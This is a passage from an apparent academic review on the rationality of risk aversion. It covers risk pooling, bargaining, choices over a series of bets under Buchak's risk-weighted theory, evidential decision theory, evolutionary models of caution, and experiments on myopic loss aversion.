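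Pooling can also lead each agent to take more risk. Suppose a safer crop gives each farmer 0.6 units every year. A farmer on her own prefers it to the risky crop, which is worth 0.5 units to her. Two farmers who share equally prefer the risky crop, which is now worth 0.73 units to each of them. They can sustain the arrangement if their discount factor is at least 0.84. With ten farmers, the risky crop would be worth about 0.97 units to each. An observer who saw them plant it but didn't know about the sharing would think they were less risk averse than they are.

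As with a series of bets, this works only if the harvests are at least partly independent. The farmers must also be able to see each other's harvests, or one with a good harvest could claim to have nothing. People may therefore prefer to pool risks with those they already know. *Risk Pooling, Commitment and Information* (Barr, 2003) reports a field experiment in which villagers could form risk-pooling contracts. These contracts were significantly correlated with the villagers' existing networks in four of the five villages where the two could be compared.

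### What caution costs in bargaining

In John Nash's bargaining model, two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains in utility over having no agreement. If they can divide $100 by agreeing and get nothing otherwise, two risk-neutral parties get $50 each. If one party instead has square-root utility and no other money, the model maximises √x × (100 − x), where x is that party's share, and that party gets only $33.33.

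The cautious party gets less because holding out risks a breakdown in negotiations. Suppose it asks for $50 and the risk-neutral party asks for $60. The cautious party would rather accept the remaining $40 than hold out for $50 if it thinks the chance of a breakdown is above 10.6%. The risk-neutral party would rather settle for $50 than hold out for $60 only if that chance is above 16.7%. The cautious party therefore has more reason to give way. An agent with linear utility and Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² would give way at the same 10.6% threshold, so either kind of caution weakens a party's bargaining position.

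Nash's model takes the parties' attitudes to risk as given, so it explains why a cautious party gets less, but not why the party is cautious. An agent that expects to bargain repeatedly has a reason to hide its caution, perhaps by sending a bolder representative. The square-root party could get $50 if the other party believed it was risk-neutral. Having $100 in savings would also raise its share, to about $47.68, because a breakdown would no longer leave it with nothing.

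In bargaining, it is sometimes better to seem more cautious. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that could leave a party worse off than no agreement. For example, suppose an investor with $100 is negotiating with a risk-neutral inventor. The investor would put all her money into a project with an even chance of bringing in $600 for the two to divide and an even chance of bringing in nothing. Under Nash's model, a risk-neutral investor would get $400 of the $600, while one with square-root utility would get about $497. Roth and Rothblum explain that the more risk-averse party needs better terms to make the agreement worth the risk.

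An agent that could stop being risk-averse would also have to consider how the change would affect its other choices. With $100 in the bank, the square-root agent would gain about $2.32 from the change each time it divided another $100 with a risk-neutral party. But it would then also accept the $200/$100 bet, which it now considers as bad as losing $25 for certain.

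## Whether later choices should govern the present one

An agent with linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p² refuses one $200/$100 bet but accepts a package of a hundred. In ordinary life the bets seldom come as a package. The agent is offered one bet today, expects more later, and will be free to refuse those. The series gives it a reason to accept today's bet only if it may treat its later choices as part of today's decision, and decision theorists disagree about whether it may.

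Whether later choices should govern the present one makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent, which values each bet at $50 whether or not others follow. It matters to anyone who wants to justify caution about small bets with a theory like Buchak's, under which bets look better together than alone.

### Three rules for a series of choices

Suppose someone offers the agent the bet once a day for 100 days, and the agent learns each result before the next offer.

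A resolute agent chooses the best overall plan on the first morning and carries it out. It values accepting every day at about $4,155 and refusing every day at nothing. It might do slightly better with a plan that depends on the results, such as stopping after heavy losses, but *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* points out that it will still accept most of the bets. On the last day, when it knows all the other results, it would value the remaining bet at −$25 if it considered that bet afresh, but it still accepts if that was its plan.

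A sophisticated agent predicts what it will prefer later and chooses what is best now, given that prediction. It reasons backwards from day 100, when only one bet will be left and it will refuse it. On day 99 it knows it will refuse the last bet, so it considers that day's bet on its own and refuses it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the agent refuses all 100 bets, although it would gladly have accepted them as a package.

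Wilkinson describes a third rule, self-predictive choice, for an agent that is unsure what it will do later. The agent assigns probabilities to its own future choices and picks the best option given those probabilities. If it is certain that it will refuse every later bet, it refuses today's, as the sophisticated agent does.

A little doubt is enough to change this. With two days left, the agent accepts today's bet if it thinks there is at least a 42% chance that it will accept tomorrow's, because tomorrow's bet would make its total uncertain anyway and today's would then add less to the spread. With 99 days to come, it only needs to expect about a 0.5% chance of accepting on each of them. An agent that is 99% sure of refusing on any given later day would therefore accept roughly the first 50 bets, and those acceptances would soon give it good reason to revise its forecast.

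The sophisticated agent's refusals also depend on when it learns the results. Thoma assumes that it learns its total only at the end, and holds that this makes no difference. That is right if the agent ignores the bets it has already accepted. If it takes them into account, a 100th bet adds about $46 to the value of the 99 unsettled ones, so it accepts. Reasoning backward from that choice, it accepts every bet, provided it starts with at least three days to go.

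### Deciding with a whole life in view

Thoma's case against considering bets one at a time uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between grand-world and small-world decision problems. A grand-world problem includes everything that could affect how the agent evaluates its options, while a small-world problem leaves some of this out. The philosopher James Joyce explicitly states that small-world choices should match grand-world ones.

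Savage and Joyce applied this requirement to how finely an agent describes outcomes. Thoma applies it to how many later choices the agent includes, and a resolute agent that refuses the $200/$100 bet in isolation fails it. She adds that Samuelson's colleague was probably already taking less favorable gambles every day by keeping some of his retirement savings in stocks.

If Buchak drops this requirement, or allows agents not to be resolute, her risk function fits almost any pattern of accepting and refusing bets. Her theory therefore recommends either near risk-neutrality about small bets or almost nothing.

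The second option is less damaging than it looks if an agent habitually looks a fixed distance ahead, because its risk function and that habit would together predict its choices well. But Buchak would still have to explain why it is reasonable to look one day ahead and not a thousand.

An agent's later life also contains risks that it can't refuse, and these affect its choice about today's bet even if it makes no plans. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, considers a planner with r(p) = p² who must decide whether to adopt a policy that is equally likely to add 2 units to society's wellbeing or remove 1. Taken alone, the policy is worth −0.25, so the planner rejects it. If society's future wellbeing is already uncertain, with an average of 100 units and a range from −5 to 205, the planner values that future at 62.03 without the policy and 62.27 with it, and so adopts the policy.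 If the planner were sure that future wellbeing would be 100 without the policy, it would reject the policy.

The same calculation undermines the refusal of the $200/$100 bet. If the rest of the agent's wealth follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $90 or more, independent of the coin, the agent accepts a single bet even on the last day. Hardly anyone knows to within $90 what they will have at the end of the year. This is a more serious problem for Buchak's account of small-stakes caution than the argument from planning, because it applies to sophisticated agents as well as resolute ones.

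Background risk does less to encourage a gamble when the gamble is large relative to that risk. In one of Wilkinson's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a 90% chance of 1 unit of value and a 1% chance of 101 units. Even a sophisticated agent that expects to choose the first option every later time will prefer the second today if enough choices follow, but with r(p) = p², this requires more than 700,000 later choices.

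Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that Buchak's theory applies only in the grand world, where it does not readily yield the Allais preferences that helped to motivate it. In the earlier example with r(p) = p², the agent valued the sure million at 1 and the riskier lottery, L3, at 0.9901. If the utility of the rest of its life has a standard deviation of just 9% of the utility of $1 million, the agent prefers L3, as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would. With a more sharply curved risk function, it would take more uncertainty to reverse the preference. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) offers two defences of her treatment of the Allais preferences, but Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with both.

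### A game between successive selves

Stefánsson doubts that the prospect of later choices gives the agent a reason to accept today. The agent can decide only whether to accept the bet on offer now. It can intend to accept tomorrow's, but tomorrow it will still be free to refuse. He therefore treats the agent as a series of selves, each with a single move in a game against the others. The only equilibrium is for every self to refuse. He compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by grazing more animals. A resolute agent would avoid this outcome, but only by sometimes acting against what it prefers at the time, which Stefánsson thinks is irrational.

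The comparison with the commons fits only the end of the series. A herder gains by overgrazing whatever the others do, but of the hundred selves, only the last is sure to refuse regardless of the others. Any earlier self would accept if it could count on one later self to do the same, because the agent prefers two bets, which it values at −$12.50, to one, which it values at −$25. As long as at least three bets remain, the agent also prefers accepting all of them to refusing all of them. So the selves mostly want the same thing, and each refuses because it can't rely on the next to accept.

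An agent that can bind itself can therefore solve the problem easily. It only needs to commit to accepting the last of the 100 bets. The self on day 99 will then accept voluntarily, as will the self on day 98, and so on back to the first. Stefánsson accepts that binding oneself is perfectly rational. Many countries bind themselves in a similar way, with laws that stop legislators from meddling with the central bank's interest rate and constitutions that restrict what later lawmakers can do.

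Stefánsson notes that the backward reasoning also fails if the agent never expects to believe that a bet is its last. Thoma further claims that, in that case, a sophisticated agent will accept the bet if it is likely enough to face it several more times.

An unknown end date removes the proof that the agent must refuse, but the agent may still refuse. Suppose that after each bet there is a 90% chance of another. If the agent expects to accept all later offers, accepting today's is worth about $155 and refusing it about $119, so it accepts. If it expects to refuse all later offers, accepting today's is worth −$25 and refusing it is worth nothing, so it refuses. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, as in a stag hunt, where both hunters may hunt hare because each expects the other to. Since accepting every offer is worth about $155 more than refusing every offer, an agent that can settle on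 either pattern has good reason to settle on accepting.

An agent that doesn't know when the bets will end can still reason backwards from a latest possible date. If it is sure that nobody will offer it bets after its 120th birthday, it can start from that day, however unlikely it is to live so long. It must then reason through tens of thousands of days, certain at every step that it will refuse from then on. This reasoning is fragile, since a doubt of half a percent a day over 99 days was enough to make the self-predictive agent accept.

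Stefánsson's argument therefore coherently explains how a rational agent could refuse bet after bet while wishing that it would accept them. The explanation applies to an agent that knows which bet is its last, sees each result as it goes, faces little other uncertainty and can't commit to even one later choice. Few people who turn down small favorable bets are in that position.

As with a package of bets, considering later choices together with the present one favors risk only when the gambles are mostly independent. Stefánsson gives the example of lifting Covid restrictions in preschools and in high schools. These gambles are not independent, because if one turns out badly, the other probably will too.

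### Paying to control one's own choices

Another objection is that violating expected utility theory can make agents certain to end up worse off than they needed to be. Briggs (2015) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that Buchak's theory can lead an agent to adopt a strategy that does worse than some available alternative in every state. The sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom, requires an agent comparing two options to ignore any part that is the same in both.

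The Allais lotteries show how such a loss can happen. L4 pays $1 million on every ticket. L3 also pays $1 million on tickets 12 to 100, but it pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on tickets 2 to 11.

1. With r(p) = p² and the utilities used before, the agent values L4 at 1 and L3 at 0.9901, so it wants L4.
2. Suppose it will learn whether the ticket is among the first eleven before it has to choose. If the ticket is one of those, it will prefer L3, because a 10/11 chance of $5 million is then worth about 1.65 to it.
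3. A sophisticated agent foresees this. For it, waiting to choose amounts to taking L3.
4. It will therefore pay a fee worth up to 0.0099 units of utility to commit itself to L4 now.

Whichever ticket comes up, the agent finishes with $1 million minus the fee. It could have waited, taken the sure million, and kept the fee. Similarly, the sophisticated agent with 100 days of bets would pay up to about $4,155 to commit itself to accepting all of them, even though it could accept them one by one for free.

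In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that agents like this are rational over time, and that they can be defended as either resolute or sophisticated choosers. The resolute agent is easy to defend because it carries out the free plan and never pays. Briggs denies that the defence works for the sophisticated agent.

The best defense of the sophisticated agent is that the free plan was never available, because the agent knew it wouldn't follow that plan. A smoker who pays a friend to lock up his cigarettes also ends up worse off than if he had kept them at home and not smoked, but few people would call the payment irrational. A critic can reply that the smoker pays because of a weakness, whereas Buchak's agent has the same risk function throughout and shows no such weakness. The conflict between its earlier and later choices comes from an attitude to risk that is reasonable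 under the theory.

This reply shows that the attitude has a cost. To show that it is irrational, the critic must also assume that a rational agent can always carry out the plan it thinks best. An agent that can do this will be resolute and won't pay the fee. If an agent can't, the cheaper plan was not an option, and it made the best choice it could. Thoma also points out that an agent can avoid a certain loss by neither paying nor accepting. Refusing all hundred bets is not worse in every possible case, because accepting them carries a 0.04% chance of losing money.

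Buchak accepts that her critics have identified some drawbacks of her theory. Which ones an agent faces depends on how it plans. A resolute agent doesn't pay to restrict its later choices, but it gives up most of its caution about small bets. A sophisticated agent can keep that caution when the rest of its wealth is nearly certain, but it will sometimes pay to stop itself from acting on that caution later.

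### Other people's choices as evidence

A person's last choice can still be part of a series if other people face similar choices. Zhao used this idea to argue that an elderly rescuer should take a risk on her last rescue. A critic could object that her decision does not control what other rescuers do. Evidential decision theory offers a reply, because under that theory her choice matters for what it indicates about other rescuers' choices as well as for what it causes.

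The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the $1 million is inside. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

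Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that evidential decision theory leads to risk neutrality in moral choices. Suppose you can either rescue one person from drowning for certain or spin a roulette wheel with a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38. A cautious person would choose the certain rescue, though the wheel saves slightly more people on average. According to Wilkinson, the universe contains a great many other agents who resemble you and face similar choices. If you spin the wheel, you learn that more of them probably do too. Morally, lives saved far away count as much as those saved nearby, and their value adds up. So you should compare a very large number of certain rescues with the same number of independent spins.

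This avoids the problem Thoma and Stefánsson disagree about, because no agent has to carry out a plan against its later preferences. But it doesn't apply to a person deciding how to invest her own savings, since the gains of distant strangers don't benefit her.

With a finite number of similar agents, the argument has the same gaps as the one about a single agent's long series of choices. Under exponential utility, risk aversion can persist through any number of repetitions, and under other attitudes to risk it may take very many to overcome. In the drowning case, 1,000 repetitions are enough for a square-root utility function, as Wilkinson suggests, but r(p) = p² requires about 16,500 rather than the suggested 1,000.

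Wilkinson therefore relies mainly on the possibility that the number is infinite, which several leading theories in cosmology imply. To compare infinite totals, he uses a special rule that counts the value within a region that keeps growing from a starting point in space and time. One outcome is better than another if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, whichever starting point is used. If the gambles are independent, the option with the higher average will produce the better outcome with probability 1, so no attitude to risk gives an agent a reason to prefer the other.

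He also considers agents who tend to do the opposite of what you do, and concludes that they don't affect the result as long as they are a minority. The result also holds if your outcome is evidence about other people's outcomes, provided this evidence weakens with distance. Even if you only think there may be infinitely many similar agents, the chance of an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss, except on what he calls extreme attitudes to risk.

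An evidentialist who wants to stay cautious could deny that distant lives matter as much as nearby ones. She could also claim that her inclination to spin the wheel already tells her what other agents will do, so her choice gives her no further evidence about them. Some evidentialists make the same argument about medical versions of Newcomb's problem. Wilkinson replies that similar agents also resemble her in how they respond to their inclinations, and she learns how she responds only by choosing. Anyone who finds risk neutrality absurd can instead treat the argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory.

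This argument does not favor either of two options with the same mean. If the wheel offered a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 37 people, a spin would rescue one person on average, the same as the certain rescue. As the region grew, the total from spinning would keep moving above and below the total from certain rescues, so by Wilkinson's rule neither outcome is better. The argument therefore gives a cautious evidentialist no reason to spin.

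## Whether natural selection turned a useful policy into a preference

Wilkinson argues that a person's choice matters because many similar agents are probably making the same one. Relatives that inherit their behavior from a common ancestor are in this position. If that behavior affects how many offspring they leave, a cautious lineage may outgrow a reckless one.

Caution could be both terminal and instrumental. An animal might prefer the sure option for its own sake, and that preference might have spread because cautious ancestors left more descendants. Hunger seems to work this way. Animals want food without thinking about reproduction, but they have that desire because ancestors that felt hunger reproduced more.

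### Shared and independent risk

Suppose every member of one lineage leaves two offspring, while members of another leave one or three with equal probability. Both lineages average two, and offspring behave as their parents did.

If the risk is shared, as in a drought or a harsh winter, all members of the risky lineage face the same outcome in each generation. Over one good and one bad generation, the risky lineage triples (3 × 1), while the cautious lineage quadruples (2 × 2). The risky lineage therefore typically grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, per generation instead of 2. After 100 generations, it is typically less than a millionth of the size of the cautious one.

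If the risk is independent, each animal's outcome is separate, as when a predator catches some animals and misses others. In a large lineage, about half the members do well in every generation, so the lineage grows by a factor of almost exactly 2. Selection then has little effect on whether animals take the gamble.

The shared case uses the same growth-rate reasoning as the Kelly criterion, but it avoids Samuelson's objection that an investor needs some reason to care about long-run growth. After enough generations, nearly all the animals alive will almost certainly be descendants of the cautious ones, whether or not anyone wants a lineage to grow. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* makes the related point that the argument for using long-run growth as the measure is much stronger in biology than in finance.

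*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha, 2011) reports two approximate formulas by the biologist John Gillespie. If we measure offspring relative to the average, shared risk reduces a type's fitness by half the variance, and independent risk reduces it by the variance divided by the population size. The variance in the example is ¼, so shared risk reduces fitness by about 12.5% per generation (the exact figure is 13.4%), while independent risk reduces it by only 0.25% in a population of 100.

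Caution about food can evolve even when the risk is independent. Okasha compares a forager that always finds 5 units of food with one that finds 1 or 9. If the number of offspring is the square root of the units of food, the first leaves 2.24 offspring and the second averages 2. This is Bernoulli's explanation with offspring in place of utility, and it requires no penalty for variable numbers of offspring.

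### Models of evolved risk attitudes

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that a random environment selects for individuals that are less averse to independent risk than to shared risk. One of his examples, which Okasha describes, compares two gambles. In the first, there is an equal chance that everyone in a population leaves nine offspring or that everyone leaves one. In the second, each individual separately has an even chance of leaving 8.5 offspring or one. An individual that cares only about its own number of offspring should choose the first gamble. But a lineage that takes the first typically multiplies by 3 each generation, while one that takes the second multiplies by 4.75.

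Okasha thinks evolutionary theory fits theories like Buchak's better than it fits expected utility theory. He cites the biologist John McNamara's result that selection favors the behavior with the highest average number of offspring, where the average gives extra weight to conditions in which the whole population does badly. If nearly everyone takes the shared gamble for one or three offspring, bad years get a weight of ¾ and good years ¼. An agent with the risk function r(p) = p² gives the same weights to the worse and better results of a fair coin toss.

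The parallel is limited because Buchak's risk function, unlike these weights, belongs to the agent and doesn't depend on what others do. If nearly everyone takes the sure two offspring, the population does equally well in all years and the weights return to ½ and ½. Her theory also can't recommend the 8.5 offspring over the nine, because it never ranks a gamble below one that is worse in every respect. The economist Philip Curry showed that expected utility theory can recommend the 8.5 if individuals care about how many offspring they have relative to everyone else. Okasha doubts that many organisms could keep track of their relative number of offspring.

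Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, assume that individuals live for one period, choose once between two actions and pass on their behavior unchanged. In one example, a sure three offspring beats a shared gamble for two or four. The gamble would match the sure option only if its better result were 4.5, because 2 × 4.5 = 3 × 3. It would then average 3.25 offspring, so the lineage needs an average of 0.25 more offspring to make up for the risk. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, also find that risk aversion evolves when reproductive risk is shared.

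Shared risk can also favor varied behavior. In another example by Brennan and Lo, action *a* yields three offspring and action *b* yields none in 60% of years, and the yields are swapped in the other 40%. An individual maximizes its expected offspring by always choosing *a*, but a lineage that always does so dies out in the first year that *a* yields none. The lineage grows fastest if its members choose *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40% of the time. It then grows by a factor of about 1.53 per generation, although its members average fewer offspring than they would by always choosing *a*.

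Other assumptions about reproduction change these results. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, review a model by Robatto and Szentes in which births and deaths happen continuously and don't depend on age. If everyone's birth rate switches between 1% and 3% a year, spending half the time at each, the population grows as fast as it would at a constant 2%, so sharing the risk doesn't slow growth. It generally does slow growth if fertility or mortality depends on age, as it does in any species that has to mature before it can breed.

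Risk can be an advantage if luck runs in families. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) finds that a lineage grows faster when children tend to inherit their parents' good or bad luck than under shared or independent risk. For example, if individuals leave one or three offspring, and each child has a ¾ chance of having the same luck as its parent, lucky branches come to make up more of the lineage. The lineage eventually grows by a factor of about 2.37 per generation, so selection would favor this gamble over always leaving two offspring.

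### Simulations

Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated the evolution of caution under independent risk. Each agent inherited a number χ between 0 and 1 and gambled once in its life. It received 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise nothing, so the mean payoff was 1 for every χ. Agents left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and 1% of offspring got a new random χ.

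In populations of 100, the average χ over 1,000 runs was about 0.69 after 950 generations, compared with the 0.5 we would expect if selection had no effect. In populations of 5,000 or 10,000, agents showed little or no caution.

An agent with χ = 0.69 still has a 31% chance of leaving no offspring, so most of these agents will accept considerable risk. A possible explanation is that, by Gillespie's formula, selection acts only weakly against moderate gambles. In a population of 100, an even chance of a payoff of 2 lowers fitness by about 1% compared with the sure option, while a one-in-ten chance of 10 lowers it by 9%. Selection therefore removes long shots much more effectively than moderate gambles.

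Humans have mostly lived in small groups within larger populations, so Hintze and colleagues also simulated 128 groups of 128 agents. Caution evolved even when half the agents moved to another group each generation. But each group filled a fixed number of places in the next generation, so agents competed only within their group. A successful group couldn't grow at the expense of the others, as it might have in reality.

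Caution faded when agents had a guaranteed payoff on top of the gamble, or when they repeated the gamble many times in one life. In small populations, it survived as many as ten repetitions. Hintze and colleagues therefore suggest that human caution evolved because of rare events with large effects on reproduction, such as competition for mates. In their model, agents become cautious because they can't repeat the gamble. Samuelson's $200/$100 bet resembles many other choices in a lifetime, so the model gives no reason to refuse it. Kolodny and Stern (2017) also found that population size and the number of decisions in a lifetime can change which behavior selection favors.

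*Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (Kendiukhov, 2024) simulated 1,000 agents evaluating the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. All of them initially believed the coin was fair. In every round, their beliefs changed slightly at random, and each agent used its belief to calculate the coin's expected value. The ten whose answers were closest to the growth rate in a run of 1,000 tosses survived, and the next 1,000 agents inherited an average of their beliefs. Eventually the agents believed tails was about 1.59 times as likely as heads.

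The selection rule nearly guarantees this result. The coin typically multiplies wealth by about 0.949 per toss, and an agent that calculates an expected value can predict that figure only by assigning tails a probability of about 61%. The agents never choose a gamble, and their survival doesn't depend on wealth or offspring. The simulation shows that selecting for accurate growth predictions produces pessimistic beliefs, but it doesn't show that cautious agents leave more descendants.

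In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) found the opposite. Their agents repeatedly chose between two random gambles and sometimes made errors. Of 15 strategies, the risk-neutral one did best when choices were fairly consistent, and a risk-seeking one when choices were very erratic. When 1,000 random strategies competed in each of 10,000 environments, the winners tended to be risk-seeking.

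Fitness in this model depends on the expected value of an agent's choices, so variability in payoffs does not itself lower fitness. According to Wu and Pulcu, the winners succeeded because they tracked differences in expected value more precisely. Risk-seeking utility probably helped by exaggerating the difference between large and small rewards, which makes random errors less likely to reverse a choice. The result is therefore compatible with that of Hintze and colleagues, who also found no advantage for caution when agents gambled often enough.

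### From offspring to money

These models mostly concern gambles over offspring, while economists usually study caution about money. A $100 bet has little effect on how many children anyone has. Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation requires genes that influence mating decisions to also influence decisions in general. Bernoulli's kind of explanation assumes less, because ancestors would have had reason to be cautious about resources if each additional amount of food increased their reproduction by less than the one before.

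Another difficulty is that people inherit different attitudes to risk. *Patrimony and the Evolution of Risk-Taking* cites twin studies in which genes account for 20% of the variation in how much financial risk people take in experimental lotteries. If one attitude were best, we might expect selection to have removed the others.

Heller and Nehama reply that a population with varied attitudes to risk grows fastest. Suppose each member can either have two offspring for certain or take a gamble that gives all who take it one offspring each or four each, with equal odds. Over many generations, a lineage that always takes the sure option and one that always gambles both typically multiply by about 2 per generation. If half the members of each generation take the sure option and the rest gamble, the lineage multiplies by 1.5 or 3 each generation, which is typically about 2.12 per generation over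 the long run.

This explains why variety is useful, but not why it's inherited. The lineage has to restore the even split in every generation, which it can't do if children copy their parents. Weak selection may be a better explanation of inherited differences. When a moderate gamble reduces fitness by less than 1%, new mutations and chance can keep many attitudes to risk in a population, as they did in the simulations by Hintze and colleagues.

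### Testing for an aversion to shared risk

If shared risk was worse for our ancestors, the evolutionary models predict that people will be more cautious when others will win or lose along with them, even if their own odds are the same. Ordinary expected utility theory doesn't predict this.

Robson and Robalino describe a test of this by Oprea and Robalino. Each subject stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. The subject earned a fixed amount per box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral subject would stack 25 boxes. On their own, subjects stacked 19.5 on average.

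Subjects took less risk when their choice also set the stacks of 30 other people and one laser decided everyone's result. They were also more cautious when they chose only for themselves but faced the same laser as 30 others, so reluctance to gamble with other people's money doesn't explain all of the extra caution. When the experimenters hung a subject's stack from the ceiling, so that she tended to win when the others lost, the extra caution disappeared.

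The direction of these results supports the prediction, but the effect was small. When subjects chose for the whole group, the exponent of their fitted utility curve fell by 0.0118 from 0.738, which would change the best stack by only about a fifth of a box. People who like to do better than others would also dislike a gamble that they win only when everyone else does. Such competitiveness could have evolved, as in Curry's model, or people could have learned it.

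Robson and Orr (2021), in *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity*, use the same idea to help explain why people invest less in shares than their caution elsewhere would suggest. Stock-market crashes hit many investors at once, so an evolved aversion to shared risk would make shares less attractive. But *To maximize or randomize?* points out that people can't necessarily distinguish shared from independent risk in everyday choices. Caution that evolved under shared risk might extend to all gambles. This would explain caution about independent bets, but it would make the theory harder to test, because equal caution about both kinds of risk would no longer count against it.

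### Whether an origin settles what an agent values

Even if selection made people cautious, it may not have given them a preference for safety. Brennan and Lo say that their results don't require individuals to have a central nervous system. A plant whose seeds germinate in different years spreads its risk without wanting anything. In a person, the same cautious behavior could come from valuing each further gain less than the last, wanting safety, or giving extra weight to bad results, and selection on behavior alone doesn't favor any one of these causes over the others.

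Robson and Robalino offer a reason selection might produce a basic preference instead of leaving individuals to work out what is useful. Suppose option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B reverses these odds. An individual that tries each option once, then commits to whichever gave more offspring (choosing at random after a tie), will pick B a third of the time. An individual born with a preference for A always picks A. Few animals have enough offspring to learn from experience which options produce more, which helps explain why they want food and sex for their own sake.

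The same reasoning may apply to rare shared disasters. An animal might live through one severe drought or none, so it could hardly learn how much caution a drought requires. It has far more experience of everyday gambles. Robson and Robalino also argue that attitudes to risk should adjust to circumstances an individual can observe. Selection may therefore have produced a fixed aversion to some dangers and a flexible policy towards ordinary risks.

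Philosophers disagree about whether the history of a mental state helps determine what it is about. Ruth Millikan and others hold that what a desire is for depends on its biological function, which comes from the effects that helped earlier desires of that kind to persist. If so, the evolutionary history of caution could help determine what cautious people want. But hunger leads to eating, eating to survival, and survival to offspring. If only the last effect counted, every evolved desire would be a desire for descendants, and nobody would want food or safety for its own sake. On any plausible version of the view, hunger is a desire for food, and an evolved desire for safety can likewise be a desire for safety.

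Critics of historical theories often use a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, in which lightning creates an exact physical copy of a person. The copy would turn down the same gambles and give the same explanations, although it has no evolutionary history. Davidson denied that the copy would have any thoughts. Someone who thinks the copy would want safety as much as the original does must hold that present psychology determines what an agent wants.

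On either view, an evolutionary benefit doesn't make a preference instrumental for the agent. A parent who learns that parental love spread because it helped genes survive doesn't discover that she only wanted to spread her genes. To find out whether someone's caution is terminal, we need to know whether she would keep it if it brought her nothing else. Someone who prefers a sure cup of coffee because she wants to be certain of getting one has no reason to change her mind when she learns that caution helped her ancestors survive droughts.

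Her caution is easier to criticise if, like Buchak's Bob, she sees it as a good way to get more coffee. A tendency that evolved because shared disasters wiped out whole lineages may be a poor guide to many small, independent gambles for coffee.

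## What experiments show about taste and circumstance

Someone who is cautious about small, independent gambles may have a lasting taste for safety, or she may be responding to her situation. Experimenters can try to find out which by offering her a gamble once and then many times, or by changing whether its payoffs add up or multiply. If her caution serves some other end, it should weaken in settings where it no longer helps, while a lasting taste should stay the same across settings.

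The table gives each view's predictions for someone offered the $200/$100 bet.

| View | One bet, then a hundred | Payoffs that add, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Concave utility for final wealth | Refuses the hundred if she would refuse one at every level of wealth they could bring | Same utility curve |
| Risk function r(p) = p², linear utility | Refuses one on its own, accepts the hundred as a package | Same risk function |
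| Aversion to each separate loss | Refuses both, unless she looks only at the total | Depends on how often she sees results |
| Growth maximisation | Accepts both, if winnings add up | Linear utility, then logarithmic |
| Danger of ruin | Refuses if losses could end play | Depends on how close she is to ruin |

### One bet or many

In *Decision Making in the Short Run* (1981), the psychologist Lola Lopes argued that averages are a poor guide for someone who will play only once. Such a person may reasonably care about the chance of coming out ahead, so Samuelson's colleague could treat one bet and a hundred differently.

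Many people treat a single gamble differently from a repeated one. Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky, in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (1992), asked people to imagine a gamble with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. They found that 43% would play it once, but 63% would play it five times. Five plays lose money overall only if all five are losses, which happens about 3% of the time.

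In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found that many people who declined a repeated gamble accepted it once they saw the distribution of its total results. People were also less willing to accept a repeated gamble when the possible loss on a single play was larger, even though the distribution of totals was the same.

In one experiment, university employees chose how to divide their retirement savings between stocks and bonds after seeing a chart of past returns. Those who saw one-year returns put about 40% into stocks, and those who saw thirty-year returns put in about 90%.

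These results are hard to explain by any fixed attitude to final wealth. A hundred bets and the distribution of their total describe the same gamble, so a utility curve or a risk function applied to the total assigns both the same value. The people who changed their minds must have been responding to how the gamble was described. This doesn't settle which of their answers was the mistake. A chart makes the usual result easy to see, but a loss with a probability of 0.04% is too small to show up as a visible bar.

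Benartzi and Thaler attribute the pattern to myopic loss aversion. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they check their results often enough to feel many small losses that later gains would have cancelled.

Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested whether people bet differently when they choose and see results less often in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997). In each of nine rounds, students could bet part of a fresh sum of money. A bet had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake, and otherwise lost the stake. One group chose its bet and saw the result every round. The other chose for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The first group bet about 50% of its money on average and the second about 67%.

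A small calculation shows how checking less often can have this effect. Suppose a student counts each cent lost as 1.5 cents. A one-cent bet is then worth ⅓ × 2.5 − ⅔ × 1.5, or about −0.17 cents, so she refuses it. Three such bets taken together lose money only if all three fail, and by the same method they are worth about +0.06 cents, so she accepts. Her choice differs between the two groups only if her loss weight is between 1.25 and about 1.56. Below that range she accepts in both groups, and above it she refuses in both.

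The two groups also differed in that students who chose for three rounds at once couldn't adjust their bets in between. And the effect may not carry over to real investing. John Beshears, James Choi and colleagues, in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?* (2017), used more realistic investments and found that showing people combined or long-run returns did not change how much they put into shares. They also found that the earlier effects disappeared when they changed the risky asset's returns or made people wait several days between choosing and learning the result. So the way a gamble is presented can change people's choices, but myopic loss aversion is not yet a reliable account of how people invest.

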